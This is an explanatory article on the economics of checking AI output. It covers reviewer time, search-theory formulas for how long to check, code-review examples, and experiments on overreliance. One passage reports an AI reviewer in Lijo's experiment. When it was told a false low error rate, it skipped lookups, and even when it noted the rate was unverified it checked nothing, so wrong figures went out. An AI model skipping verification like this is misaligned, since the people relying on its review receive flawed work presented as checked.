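# The economics of checking AI output: why people accept work they have not verified, and what changes that

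## What does it cost to check AI output, and what does it cost to accept it?

When an AI system drafts a report, a program or a legal filing, somebody usually has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Approving the draft often takes one click, while checking that it is right can take minutes or hours. The economics of checking AI output is the study of how people at work respond to that difference. The checking cost is the time and effort a reviewer needs to find out whether an output is right, and the acceptance cost is what it takes to approve the output without examining it.

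*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares checking AI output with accepting it in a thought experiment. Two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief, a page of figures from three companies' filings that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One spends 34 minutes checking the draft against the filings and correcting two wrong figures. The other reads the draft, likes it and sends it after six minutes with both errors still in it.

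By the clock, the quick analyst saved 84 minutes and the careful one 56. Lijo calls this the stopwatch view and prefers a ledger view, which follows the work until somebody uses the result. On the ledger, the quick analyst has borrowed 28 minutes against two wrong figures, and whoever finds the figures will set the rate of interest. Lijo concludes that this analyst has saved nothing yet, which is slightly too strong. If a colleague spots both errors at the next meeting and fixes them in five minutes, the quick analyst did come out ahead. If a board acts on the figures, the errors could cost weeks. The answer turns on the downstream cost, meaning the time or money that people lose when a defect comes to light only after someone has used the output. Neither analyst knows that cost when deciding how long to spend, and neither knows whether the draft contains an error at all. The careful analyst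 would have spent most of the 34 minutes on a flawless draft too. (Lijo also derives a formula for how long a check should last, given how often drafts are wrong.)

Lijo's title comes from a story about the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once and saved 44 seconds, but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. Gilbreth helped invent the time-and-motion study, in which an observer breaks a job into its parts and times each one. He, Lillian Gilbreth and Frederick Taylor developed it in the early 20th century to make industrial work more efficient, and the Gilbreths took it into health care in 1914, according to *The potential of task-shifting in scaling up services*, which timed nurses' work in Tanzania.

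### What a check consists of

A reviewer first has to understand the output, and the effort this takes is easy to underestimate with AI drafts. People who write a program or an analysis themselves understand it by the time they finish. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that scientists who delegate their analyses to AI agents lose this by-product and have to acquire the understanding separately, in a second pass. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes that pass for a scientific paper. The reviewer picks out the central claims, finds the evidence for each, recovers unstated assumptions, and asks whether the evidence supports the paper's conclusions. Much of this is reconstruction, because prose presents a web of claims and evidence in a single order. When an AI system wrote the text, there may never have been a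 worked-out argument to reconstruct.

Gathering evidence adds its own time and expense. The analyst has to open three filings and find the right table in each. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent fact-checks AI-written misinformation, web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a check. Some evidence requires a subscription, so people who cannot pay for one cannot do certain checks.

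Another way to check output is to test it by running the program, recomputing the total, or trying an unusual case. This takes time, and according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), it can also require scarce expertise, access to realistic data, coordination with another team, and the authority to run a risky rehearsal. Getting permission for a test may take a week, even if running it takes only one command.

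Repair comes last, and only if the reviewer finds a defect. It is best counted separately from checking, since the reviewer has to search even when there is nothing to find. Repair can mean replacing one figure, or discarding the draft and doing the task by hand, on top of the effort already spent checking.

### Why production has become cheaper faster than checking

Checking AI output can cost far more than producing it. Two of the cheaper models in *VEX-Bench* wrote articles for about 0.1 cents each, while the AI agent that fact-checked them cost more than 20 cents per article. The ratio is smaller for more expensive writing models, and the figures assume a fee of 2.5 cents per web search. A human fact-checker would cost far more than the AI agent.

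Ma argues that better AI may not close the gap, because improved generation lets one person produce many more plausible documents with almost no extra effort, while somebody still has to apply an improved checker to each one. A competent-looking paper also used to be some evidence of quality, since writing one usually took a good deal of time and expertise, which careless people seldom put in. Ma is writing about science, but the same was true of a consultant's memo or a draft contract.

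Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this asymmetry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it does not depend on computing power. It is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the truth comes out, divided by the expert's experience. That time ranges from milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler (the software that translates source code into a runnable program) to years for a venture-capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as costly because the expert is answerable for the outcome throughout, so their measure is broader than the checking cost defined above. Their result that human checking falls further and further behind is also partly due to how they define verification. Once a check becomes mechanical, such as a pass-or-fail software test,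 they reclassify it as production, so only the slow checks still count as verification.

A reviewer with limited time is less likely to catch an error in a longer document. Suppose a document contains one false claim and the reviewer can check five claims at random. The chance of checking the false one is one in two if the document makes ten claims, but one in ten if it makes fifty. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model this with Bayesian probability and find that a successful partial check becomes weaker evidence about the whole document as the document grows, unless the time for checking grows with it.

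Checking legal citations has become more work in practice. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and looked up every case they cited. With early models, around 25% of the citations were fabricated or attached to the wrong case. The share fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to verify. So a lawyer using a newer model could have more checking to do even if the error rate is lower.

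AI can do some of the checking. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, an agent running the 2025 model GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the bad citations in a set of short excerpts, averaging 15.3 steps per excerpt. But its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55%, so someone would still have to review what it flagged.

### Where checking is cheap and where it costs as much as the task

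Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. The AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives sudoku as the standard example, because a puzzle is hard to solve but trivial to check. A program with thorough tests is also easy to check, since the tests run in seconds and exercise many cases. But someone had to write those tests, so part of the work of checking was done earlier, and the same tests can check every later version of the program.

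Tasks in the middle take about as long to check as to do. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers and writing some data-processing programs, where following another person's code is as slow as writing one's own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested AI models as checkers of other models' answers, similarly reports that a checker can use a shortcut on a sudoku solution, but that confirming a matrix product takes essentially the same knowledge as computing it. Wei adds that some output takes longer to check than to write, such as an essay full of factual statements.

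The difficulty of checking depends as much on the reviewer's question as on the type of output. Checking that a program does its job may be quick, but *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that showing the same program has no security holes can require a full audit. The analysts' brief also becomes harder to check if it recommends which of the three companies to buy instead of reporting figures. No table in the filings gives the answer, so the reviewer has to repeat the original task by reading the filings, weighing them and seeing whether the same conclusion follows.

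A single page can need several kinds of checks. In a legal brief, a database lookup shows whether a cited case exists and a text search shows whether a quotation is accurate, but someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument. A lawyer with limited time must choose which checks to do and, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes, usually has no data on where the AI tool tends to fail.

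Wei also argues that developers can train AI most easily on tasks whose answers are quick to verify. If that is right, AI will tend to be most reliable on those tasks, and a larger share of its errors will be in work that is hard to check.

### One change through code review

Much of the evidence on checking comes from software teams, because most steps in their reviews leave a timed record. Suppose a shop's website charges sales tax twice on discounted goods. A developer asks an AI coding agent to fix this, and the agent changes twelve lines in two files, working on a separate copy of the code. The developer then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. A colleague reviewing the PR sees the results of the team's automatic tests and a diff, which shows only the lines added, removed or changed.

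The reviewer can leave comments, request changes or approve. An approval without a written comment is a silent approval. It is an imperfect sign of shallow review, since a reviewer who studied the change for an hour and found nothing wrong may leave the same record. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code, and it soon runs on the live site.

Now suppose the fix also removes tax for customers abroad. This is an escaped defect, meaning one that has passed review and reached users. When somebody notices, the team can revert the fix by merging another change that undoes it. That may take minutes, but it doesn't correct the invoices already sent.

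Accepting the change in this story took one click. The diff showed twelve lines and none of the invoicing code that depends on them, so to catch the defect, the reviewer would have had to look beyond the diff and then try an order from a foreign address. A test for foreign orders would have caught it at once, but nobody had written one. Jarmak warns that passing tests are evidence only about the behaviour they cover, that AI-written tests can repeat the code's mistaken assumptions, and that reviewers who see every test pass may approve a change more quickly even when the risk lies elsewhere. A large diff with weak tests is the worst combination, because checking it takes far more work than accepting it.

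### Who pays

Checking the tax fix properly would have taken the reviewer's time and attention, and the employer would have paid wages for that time. The submitter could have done part of the work by writing the missing test before opening the PR. Once the defect reached customers, they had to deal with the consequences, along with whoever answered their complaints.

People who don't check AI output can easily shift the work or the risk to others. Liu and colleagues note that when lawyers or people representing themselves do not check the citations in a filing, opposing counsel, law clerks and judges have to do it. They found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and some of the attorneys responsible told the court that they had lacked the time to check. Catalini and colleagues describe the same transfer from firms to the public, where a firm that deploys unverified AI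 work keeps the savings and others carry much of the risk.

The number of readers also matters. Ma points out that an author has to lay out an argument clearly only once, while an unclear argument makes extra work for every reader who wants to verify it. If a report has forty readers and each needs ten minutes to trace a figure to its source, they spend almost seven hours in total, which the writer could have saved them by noting where the figure came from.

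### Overreliance and automation bias

The quick analyst's mistake is called overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts delegating a task to AI when one should not have. Overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind, so a reviewer can distrust a draft thoroughly and still approve it because the deadline is in ten minutes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite failure, rejecting correct output, under-reliance.

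Automation bias is one possible cause, though writers often use the term as a synonym. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the reviewer overlooks the foreign orders because every test passed. In a commission error, a person follows advice that is wrong.

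Overreliance can also occur without any bias. Suppose a reviewer knows that one draft in a thousand is wrong and that an error takes ten minutes to fix later. Skipping a half-hour check is then sensible, even though the reviewer will occasionally accept a wrong draft. A count of wrong drafts accepted cannot distinguish this reviewer from one who never thought of checking. Making the consequences of an error more serious might distinguish them, because the reviewer who had weighed the consequences should start to check, while the other should carry on as before.

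## How much checking is worth the time it takes?

The decision to skip a half-hour check is simple when errors are rare and easy to fix. Most drafts are harder to judge, because errors may be more common or take more work to fix, and the reviewer can also stop after five minutes instead of thirty. Lijo derives a formula for how long to keep checking. It is one independent researcher's model, and Lijo has tested it only on AI reviewers, not on people. The underlying mathematics is much older and comes from naval research on finding submarines and downed pilots.

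### How the chance of finding a defect grows

Suppose an AI draft contains a defect with probability q, and the reviewer looks for it for V minutes. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding a defect that is there is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the search time, the average number of minutes a reviewer needs to find it. If κ is five minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of defects, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%. Every further five minutes finds 63% of whatever is left, so the returns shrink but never quite reach zero.

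The curve comes from search theory. Koopman (1957), a mathematician at Columbia University, publicly described work that had first appeared in a confidential 1946 report for the US Navy, and *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) retraces the derivation. A searcher crosses an area of sea along an unplanned path. The path can be divided into many short stretches, each with the same small, independent chance of passing close enough to spot the target. The chance of missing it on every stretch is the product of many numbers slightly below one, which comes to e^(−WL/A) for a path of length L, a detection width W and an area A. The searcher can never be certain of finding the target, because some of the path will cross water already searched. Someone who reads a draft in no fixed order similarly rereads some lines and skips others.

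Checking a random sample of claims gives nearly the same curve. If a reader checks b of the n claims in a long document and f of them are false, Bańka and Chudziak show that the chance of missing every false one is roughly e^(−bf/n). In one example, an unreliable document has two false claims, and the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the document is reliable. To be 80% confident that it is reliable, the reader has to check five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80, and find no false ones.

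### When another minute stops paying

A defect that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that slips through costs c minutes downstream, and c is larger than R. The expected cost of checking for V minutes is therefore

V + q · s(V) · R + q · (1 − s(V)) · c

which adds up the checking time, the average repair time and the average downstream cost. Lijo leaves out the time spent writing the prompt and waiting for the draft at this step, since it is the same however long the reviewer checks.

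Finding a defect saves c − R minutes. At the start of a check, the reviewer has a chance of about q/κ per minute of finding one, so each minute spent saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. If that is less than one, even the first minute is a loss, and later minutes are worse. Setting it equal to one gives the break-even error rate:

q† = κ/(c − R)

Below q†, the best policy is not to check. Above it, the reviewer should carry on until the chance that the draft had a defect and the check missed it, q · e^(−V/κ), has fallen to q†. That happens after

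V* = κ ln(q/q†)

minutes. Because the reviewer always stops at the same point, defects escape at the rate q† no matter how many there were to begin with. Below the threshold every defect escapes, so the rate is simply q. Lijo combines the two cases as min(q, q†).

Koopman's searchers had a fixed amount of effort to divide among several regions. In Engler's account of the solution, a region gets no effort unless the target is likely enough to be there, and above that threshold the effort grows with the logarithm of the likelihood. Lijo applies this to a single region and replaces the fixed budget with a price on time. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) similarly balanced the cost of time against the cost of errors for industrial inspectors. Koopman's version suits a reviewer with one afternoon to check twenty drafts of similar length and importance,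 who should start with the drafts most likely to be wrong and may never reach the safest ones.

### A worked example

If looking for an error takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours (600 minutes) later, checking breaks even at an error rate of 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate (q) | Best checking time | Defective drafts per 1,000 | Caught | Escaped | Average total cost per draft |
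|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 100 | 91.5 | 8.5 | 18.3 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | none | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 min |

When a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the same 8.5 defects per thousand still reach the people who use the drafts. Quality improves only when the error rate falls below 0.85%, because the reviewer then has no checking left to cut.

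Checking matters a great deal at 10%, since sending every draft unchecked would lose an average of 60 minutes per draft. At 1% it hardly matters, since the best check reduces the average time lost from 6.0 minutes by only about four seconds.

Any tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes of checking, provided the rate stays above q†. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would save as much checking as going from 90% to 99%, but only if an escaped defect wasted more than about 84 hours. In the ten-hour example, that improvement saves only the remaining 0.8 minutes of checking. Users benefit instead, because escaped defects fall from 8.5 to 1 per thousand.

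### Trusting the model too much, or too little

The reviewer decides how long to check based on an estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose a model errs on 10% of drafts and the reviewer thinks it errs on 1%. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 85 defective drafts per thousand go out instead of 8.5. The average total time per draft, including time lost to defects, rises from 18.3 minutes to 51.8.

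More generally, let the reviewer underestimate the error rate by a factor of m. This shortens the check by κ ln m minutes and raises the escape rate from q† to mq†. Each of the extra escapes costs c − R minutes more than it would have if the reviewer had found it. Since q†(c − R) equals κ, the extra escapes cost κ(m − 1) minutes per draft in total. Subtracting the time saved on checking leaves a net loss of

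κ(m − 1 − ln m)

For m = 10 and κ = 5, the loss is 33.5 minutes per draft, but anyone timing the reviewer would see a gain of about 12 minutes, partly because a reviewer who finds fewer defects also spends less time fixing them.

The formula also covers distrust, with m below one. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold spends 11.5 unnecessary minutes checking but gets 4.5 back through fewer escapes, for a net loss of 7.0. Trusting too much by the same factor is worse because escaped defects rise in proportion to the mistake, while checking time changes only with its logarithm. Small misjudgments do little harm in either direction. Misjudging the error rate by a factor of two loses 1.5 minutes if the reviewer trusts too much and 1.0 if the reviewer trusts too little. Misjudging c − R has the same effect, because the best checking time depends only on q(c − R) and κ. For the same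 reason, an employee who bears only part of the downstream cost will check less.

Lijo concludes that anyone who must be wrong about a model should be "wrong in the paranoid direction". That is good advice when errors are common, but not when the model is accurate. A reviewer can't spend less than zero minutes checking, so the loss from trusting too much is limited. If the true error rate is 1%, a reviewer who trusts the model completely loses only four seconds per draft, while one who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses seven minutes. In this example, overestimating the error rate tenfold loses more time than trusting the model completely whenever the true rate is below about 3.1%.

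### Cheaper checking compared with a better model

The break-even rate q† depends on the search time κ but not on the model's error rate. Suppose the AI gives a page reference for every figure, and this halves κ from 5 minutes to 2.5. The break-even rate then halves too, to 0.42%. For a model that errs 10% of the time, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and escaped defects fall from 8.5 to 4.2 per thousand. The tenfold better model in the table saved more time but did not reduce escaped defects.

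When a model is more accurate, faster searching can increase the time worth spending on a check. At an error rate of 1%, halving the search time lengthens the best check from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, but the average total loss from checking time and missed errors still falls from 5.9 minutes to 4.7. At 0.5%, the best choice changes from not checking to checking for about 25 seconds. Lijo calculates that a small cut in search time reduces the reviewer's own working time only when the error rate is more than about 2.8 times q†, or 2.3% here. A manager who judges the page references by hours saved could therefore conclude that they had failed.

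Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, offers some evidence that review can take less work without the AI becoming more accurate. Ahuja ran six document tasks from financial services on four AI models. Some runs asked only for the answer, while others also required a source passage and a stated confidence for each item. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.8% with these additions, but the share of items a reviewer would have to inspect to keep errors to at most 1% of all items fell from 100% to 49%. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off for review on half the cases and tested it on the other half, where errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the AI reread and correct its own work reduced the share only slightly further, to 44%, and took 2.3 times as long as asking only for the answer.

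These figures come from calculation, and no human reviewers took part. The 100% follows almost entirely from Ahuja's assumption that a reviewer without confidence scores has no basis for skipping anything. In Lijo's terms, confidence scores sort the output into items with a high q and items with a low q, rather than making each check faster. This helps only if the scores are accurate, and when the AI summarised real company filings, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct items from incorrect ones.

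### If the search does not follow the curve

Lijo's most surprising result, that a better model leaves the number of escaped defects unchanged, depends heavily on the exponential detection curve. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), a paper on soldiers looking for military targets, cites a visual search experiment that supports the curve. Trained observers looked for a small bright spot on a plain background, and the curve fitted their search times well. The curve fits a mixed group of observers less well. In one test of 42 observers, the fastest worked 75% to 85% faster than the average.

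Some observers also never found the target, even with unlimited time. If the same is true of reviewers, a better model does improve quality. Suppose the reviewer cannot see a fifth of defects, like the unlisted invoicing code in the sales-tax example. At an error rate of 10%, about 28 defects per thousand then escape under the best policy. At 1%, checking is no longer worth the time, and 10 escape. The reviewer would not catch the invisible defects even with more time, so the only way to reduce them is for the AI to make fewer.

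A methodical reviewer changes the result in the opposite direction. Someone who ticks off each figure against the filings never covers the same ground twice, so every minute is as productive as the last until the list runs out. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) mentions birds that forage like this. Suppose a full pass takes ten minutes and catches everything, so that the average search time is still five minutes. The reviewer should then check either the whole draft or none of it, and the break-even error rate is 10/590, or 1.7%. If the model errs 10% of the time, the reviewer checks every draft and no defects get through. If the error rate falls to 1%, the reviewer checks none and ten defects per thousand drafts get through. The finished work is therefore worse with the better model, even though the average total time per draft has fallen from 11 minutes to 6.

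De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but not for others, and extended Koopman's solution to any detection curve. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, use the exponential curve to model firms that verify AI answers and resell them. Both they and Lijo assume the curve, so their agreement adds no evidence for it.

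Lijo tried two alternative curves, one in which the reviewer finds most defects early and one in which the search starts slowly and speeds up. In both, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate drifted as the AI improved. The result about trust held up much better. With any curve, the value of another minute of checking is proportional to the error rate the reviewer expects, so expecting fewer errors never justifies a longer check. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the over-trusting reviewer was faster and let more defects through. In the other, the over-trusting reviewer was no slower and let no fewer defects through.

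### If there are several defects, or the reviewer can stop early

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one defect and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. In practice, drafts often contain several errors, and reviewers adjust how long they check based on what they find. How much these differences matter depends on how the errors are spread.

If defects occur independently, so that the number per draft follows a Poisson distribution, Ferguson's result shows that a fixed checking time is best even for a reviewer who is free to stop, because the number of defects found so far carries no information about how many are left. The formulas still hold, with q as the average number of defects per draft and q† as the average number left at the end.

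*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) describes a similar rule, from a 1988 paper by Dalal and Mallows, for software testers who do not know even the average number of bugs. If testing costs f per day, a bug costs c more to fix after release than before, and testers find each bug at a rate of μ per day, the average number of bugs left at the best stopping time is f/(cμ). This is q† in different notation, since 1/μ is the search time and c is already net of the cost of an early repair. The number left can be large. In a simulated example with 1,250 bugs, where the extra cost of a late fix was only a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, testers following the rule would ship after 82 days with about 261 bugs still in the program.

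Errors may instead cluster, with some drafts careless throughout and others clean. In Ferguson's analysis, finding an error then raises the expected number remaining, so a reviewer who finds a wrong figure in such a draft should look harder. If a draft can contain only one defect, the reviewer should stop after finding it. In Lijo's analysis of this last case, escapes are 0.60% at an error rate of 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more defects escape when the model is better. This is because at high error rates the reviewer has already repaired many of the drafts, leaving fewer that could still contain an undetected one.

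One round of proofreading does not catch every error. *Stopping rules for proofreading*, by Ferguson and Hardwick, studies a manuscript with an unknown number of misprints that is proofread repeatedly. Lijo's formulas also assume that every repair works, but fixing one bug in a program often creates another. False alarms would add repair time without letting more defects through.

### If nobody knows the error rate

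The formula for V* requires a value of q for the specific task, but reviewers seldom have one, and an average over many tasks can mislead them. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of routine briefs and 19% of unusual ones, and handles equal numbers of each. A reviewer who knows only the 10% average will spend 12.3 minutes on every brief, instead of less than one minute on routine briefs and about 15.5 on unusual ones. Overestimating the AI also affects whether people use it. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers choose whether to give the AI a task and how thoroughly to check the result, and Lijo notes that optimistic workers in the paper's model delegate too much.

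The downstream loss is just as uncertain, and Lijo doesn't try to measure it. The 600 minutes is an average, so a certain loss of ten hours counts the same in the model as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a thousand hours. A small firm might survive losing ten hours but not a thousand, so it has good reason to check for longer than V*.

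## Do reviewers weigh these costs in experiments?

The checking formula assumes that a reviewer compares the effort of a check with the loss it might prevent. The idea that people do this with AI output comes mainly from five experiments in which online workers solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran these experiments, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, to explain why earlier studies had repeatedly found that people accept wrong AI answers just as often when the AI also gives its reasons. Researchers had previously blamed cognitive biases or excessive trust.

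Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading the AI's explanations in earlier experiments had been too much work. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes one of those experiments. Participants could check an AI's answer about a passage by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation, and both took about the same effort.

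### The maze experiments

Participants had to say which of four possible exits a maze's path led to. The AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes. In pilot tests, people working alone got 83.5% right, so participants had little to gain from always following the AI or always ignoring it. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Someone guessing at random would accept 25% of them.

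The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a written list of turns ("left, left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake.

The table gives the main differences in overreliance, with 95% credible intervals. The differences are estimates from a statistical model and appear to be in log-odds, not percentage points. If so, a difference of 1.7 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five and a half times as high.

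| Study | Comparison | Maze | Increase in overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium maze instead of easy, no explanation | – | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| 1 | No explanation instead of a highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | No explanation instead of a highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | No explanation instead of a highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
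| 2 | Written turns instead of a highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | Written turns instead of a highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | No explanation instead of a highlight that stops at the wall | Hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent per correct answer instead of 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | No explanation instead of a highlighted route | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

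In an easy maze, people can find the exit about as quickly as they can follow the AI's route, so highlighting the route saved them almost no time and barely changed overreliance. Solving a hard maze takes a long search, while spotting a line that crosses a wall takes much less effort. The written directions described the same route and contained the same mistake, but participants had to trace each word onto the grid, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that effort matters, because the information was the same and only the effort needed to use it changed.

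In the medium mazes, highlighting did better than written turns but not clearly better than no explanation, contrary to one of the team's preregistered predictions. The team suggests that these mazes may not have been hard enough.

In Study 3, the most obvious explanation turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But the group had only 15 people, and they didn't have to check the line themselves because the blue appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it was more like a failing software test than an explanation. The result shows that people will act on a clear error signal, but someone has to build a system that can produce one.

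The 114 participants in Study 4 did half of their mazes for one cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents, and they overrelied on the AI less at the higher rate. Study 4 is the only one of the five studies to test whether people respond to what a mistake costs them. The test was small because each person saw only two wrong suggestions at each rate.

Study 5 measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits, and the second amount changed until they had no preference. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted route than for the written turns, or just under two cents per maze. This independently supports the account because the evidence that people found the highlighting more useful doesn't depend on how many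 errors they caught.

The five studies had 731 participants, but the first three shared some of them. The people who saw highlighted routes in Study 2 were the same people as in Study 1, and Study 3 reused three earlier groups and added only 31 people. An unusual group in Study 1 would have affected all three results.

### When explanations do not help people verify

Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two studies with a similar design, using questions about Wikipedia passages in which the AI highlighted the sentence containing its answer. They stopped both early because no large effect appeared. Their explanation is that even the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was easy to skim, and at least 17 of 57 participants in one group described skimming. This is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and the claim that people weigh the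 effort of checking is hard to refute if researchers decide afterwards which tasks took a lot of effort.

A later experiment, reported in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the opposite of the maze result. Explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The explanations were feature-based, meaning they showed which parts of the input influenced the AI. A highlighted maze route is visibly wrong if it crosses a wall, but a list of influential features has no such visible sign of error. If an AI rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's short credit history, a loan officer still has to know how much a short history should matter.

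The two results are compatible if explanations help only when they make errors easy to detect. But they rule out the simpler claim that explanations help most on the hardest tasks, which was the first prediction as Vasconcelos and colleagues stated it, though they list feature-style explanations among the cases they did not test.

There is some support from a text-editing task. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in one of which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with AI suggestions. In both, overreliance was lowest with full explanations, higher with partial ones, and highest with none.

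### An AI reviewer that knows the error rate

None of the maze studies told participants how often the AI was wrong, although the checking formula depends on it. Lijo varied the error rate, but used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The drafts were briefs with nine figures from three companies' filings, and Lijo planted at most one wrong figure in each, such as a number with transposed digits or one belonging to another company. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong.

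When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in about 96% of the 120 reviews it looked up either every line or none. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up every line in 54% of them, and from 10% upwards it always did. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the formula predicts, but no individual review followed that curve.

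That policy suits a methodical reviewer, but this reviewer's first lookup caught more errors than later ones did. In a separate test with a fixed number of lookups, it caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At an error rate of 5%, a single well-chosen lookup would have taken about 23 minutes per draft on average, including the expected loss from missed errors, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check. The reviewer lost a few minutes per draft by not using the single-lookup option.

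Lijo then gave the reviewer a false error rate. Of 40 drafts, 12 (30%) contained a wrong figure, and the reviewer caught all 12 when it had the true rate. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the instructions, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error.

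The size of this effect depends heavily on whether the false rate was above or below the 4.5% threshold. At 3%, not checking was the right decision for a reviewer who believed the rate. If Lijo had said 6%, the reviewer would probably have checked most drafts in full, even though 6% is still only a fifth of the true rate.

The reviewer also missed errors only when it did not look up the relevant line. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. These results come from one AI model with its costs written into its instructions, and Lijo says that they are not direct evidence about people. A human reviewer may also look at an error without noticing it.

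### What people do when mistakes cost them money

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Three of the experiments varied the stakes. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives, and could always say "I don't know". The AI model almost always answered these questions wrong. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

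In the third experiment (843 people), which reminded participants of the payments before every question, the results were as follows.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for AI advice (of six) | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |

Payment changed people's behavior as we would expect if they weigh costs. When AI was available, payment led people to ask for less advice, decline more often and get more answers right. In the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have been overriding the AI more often.

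But the response was far too small given the payoffs. In the third experiment, participants with both AI and stakes would have lost an average of about 36 cents each over the six questions, against base pay of £0.30. They would have lost nothing if they had declined every time. Participants with stakes but no AI would have lost only about 3 cents.

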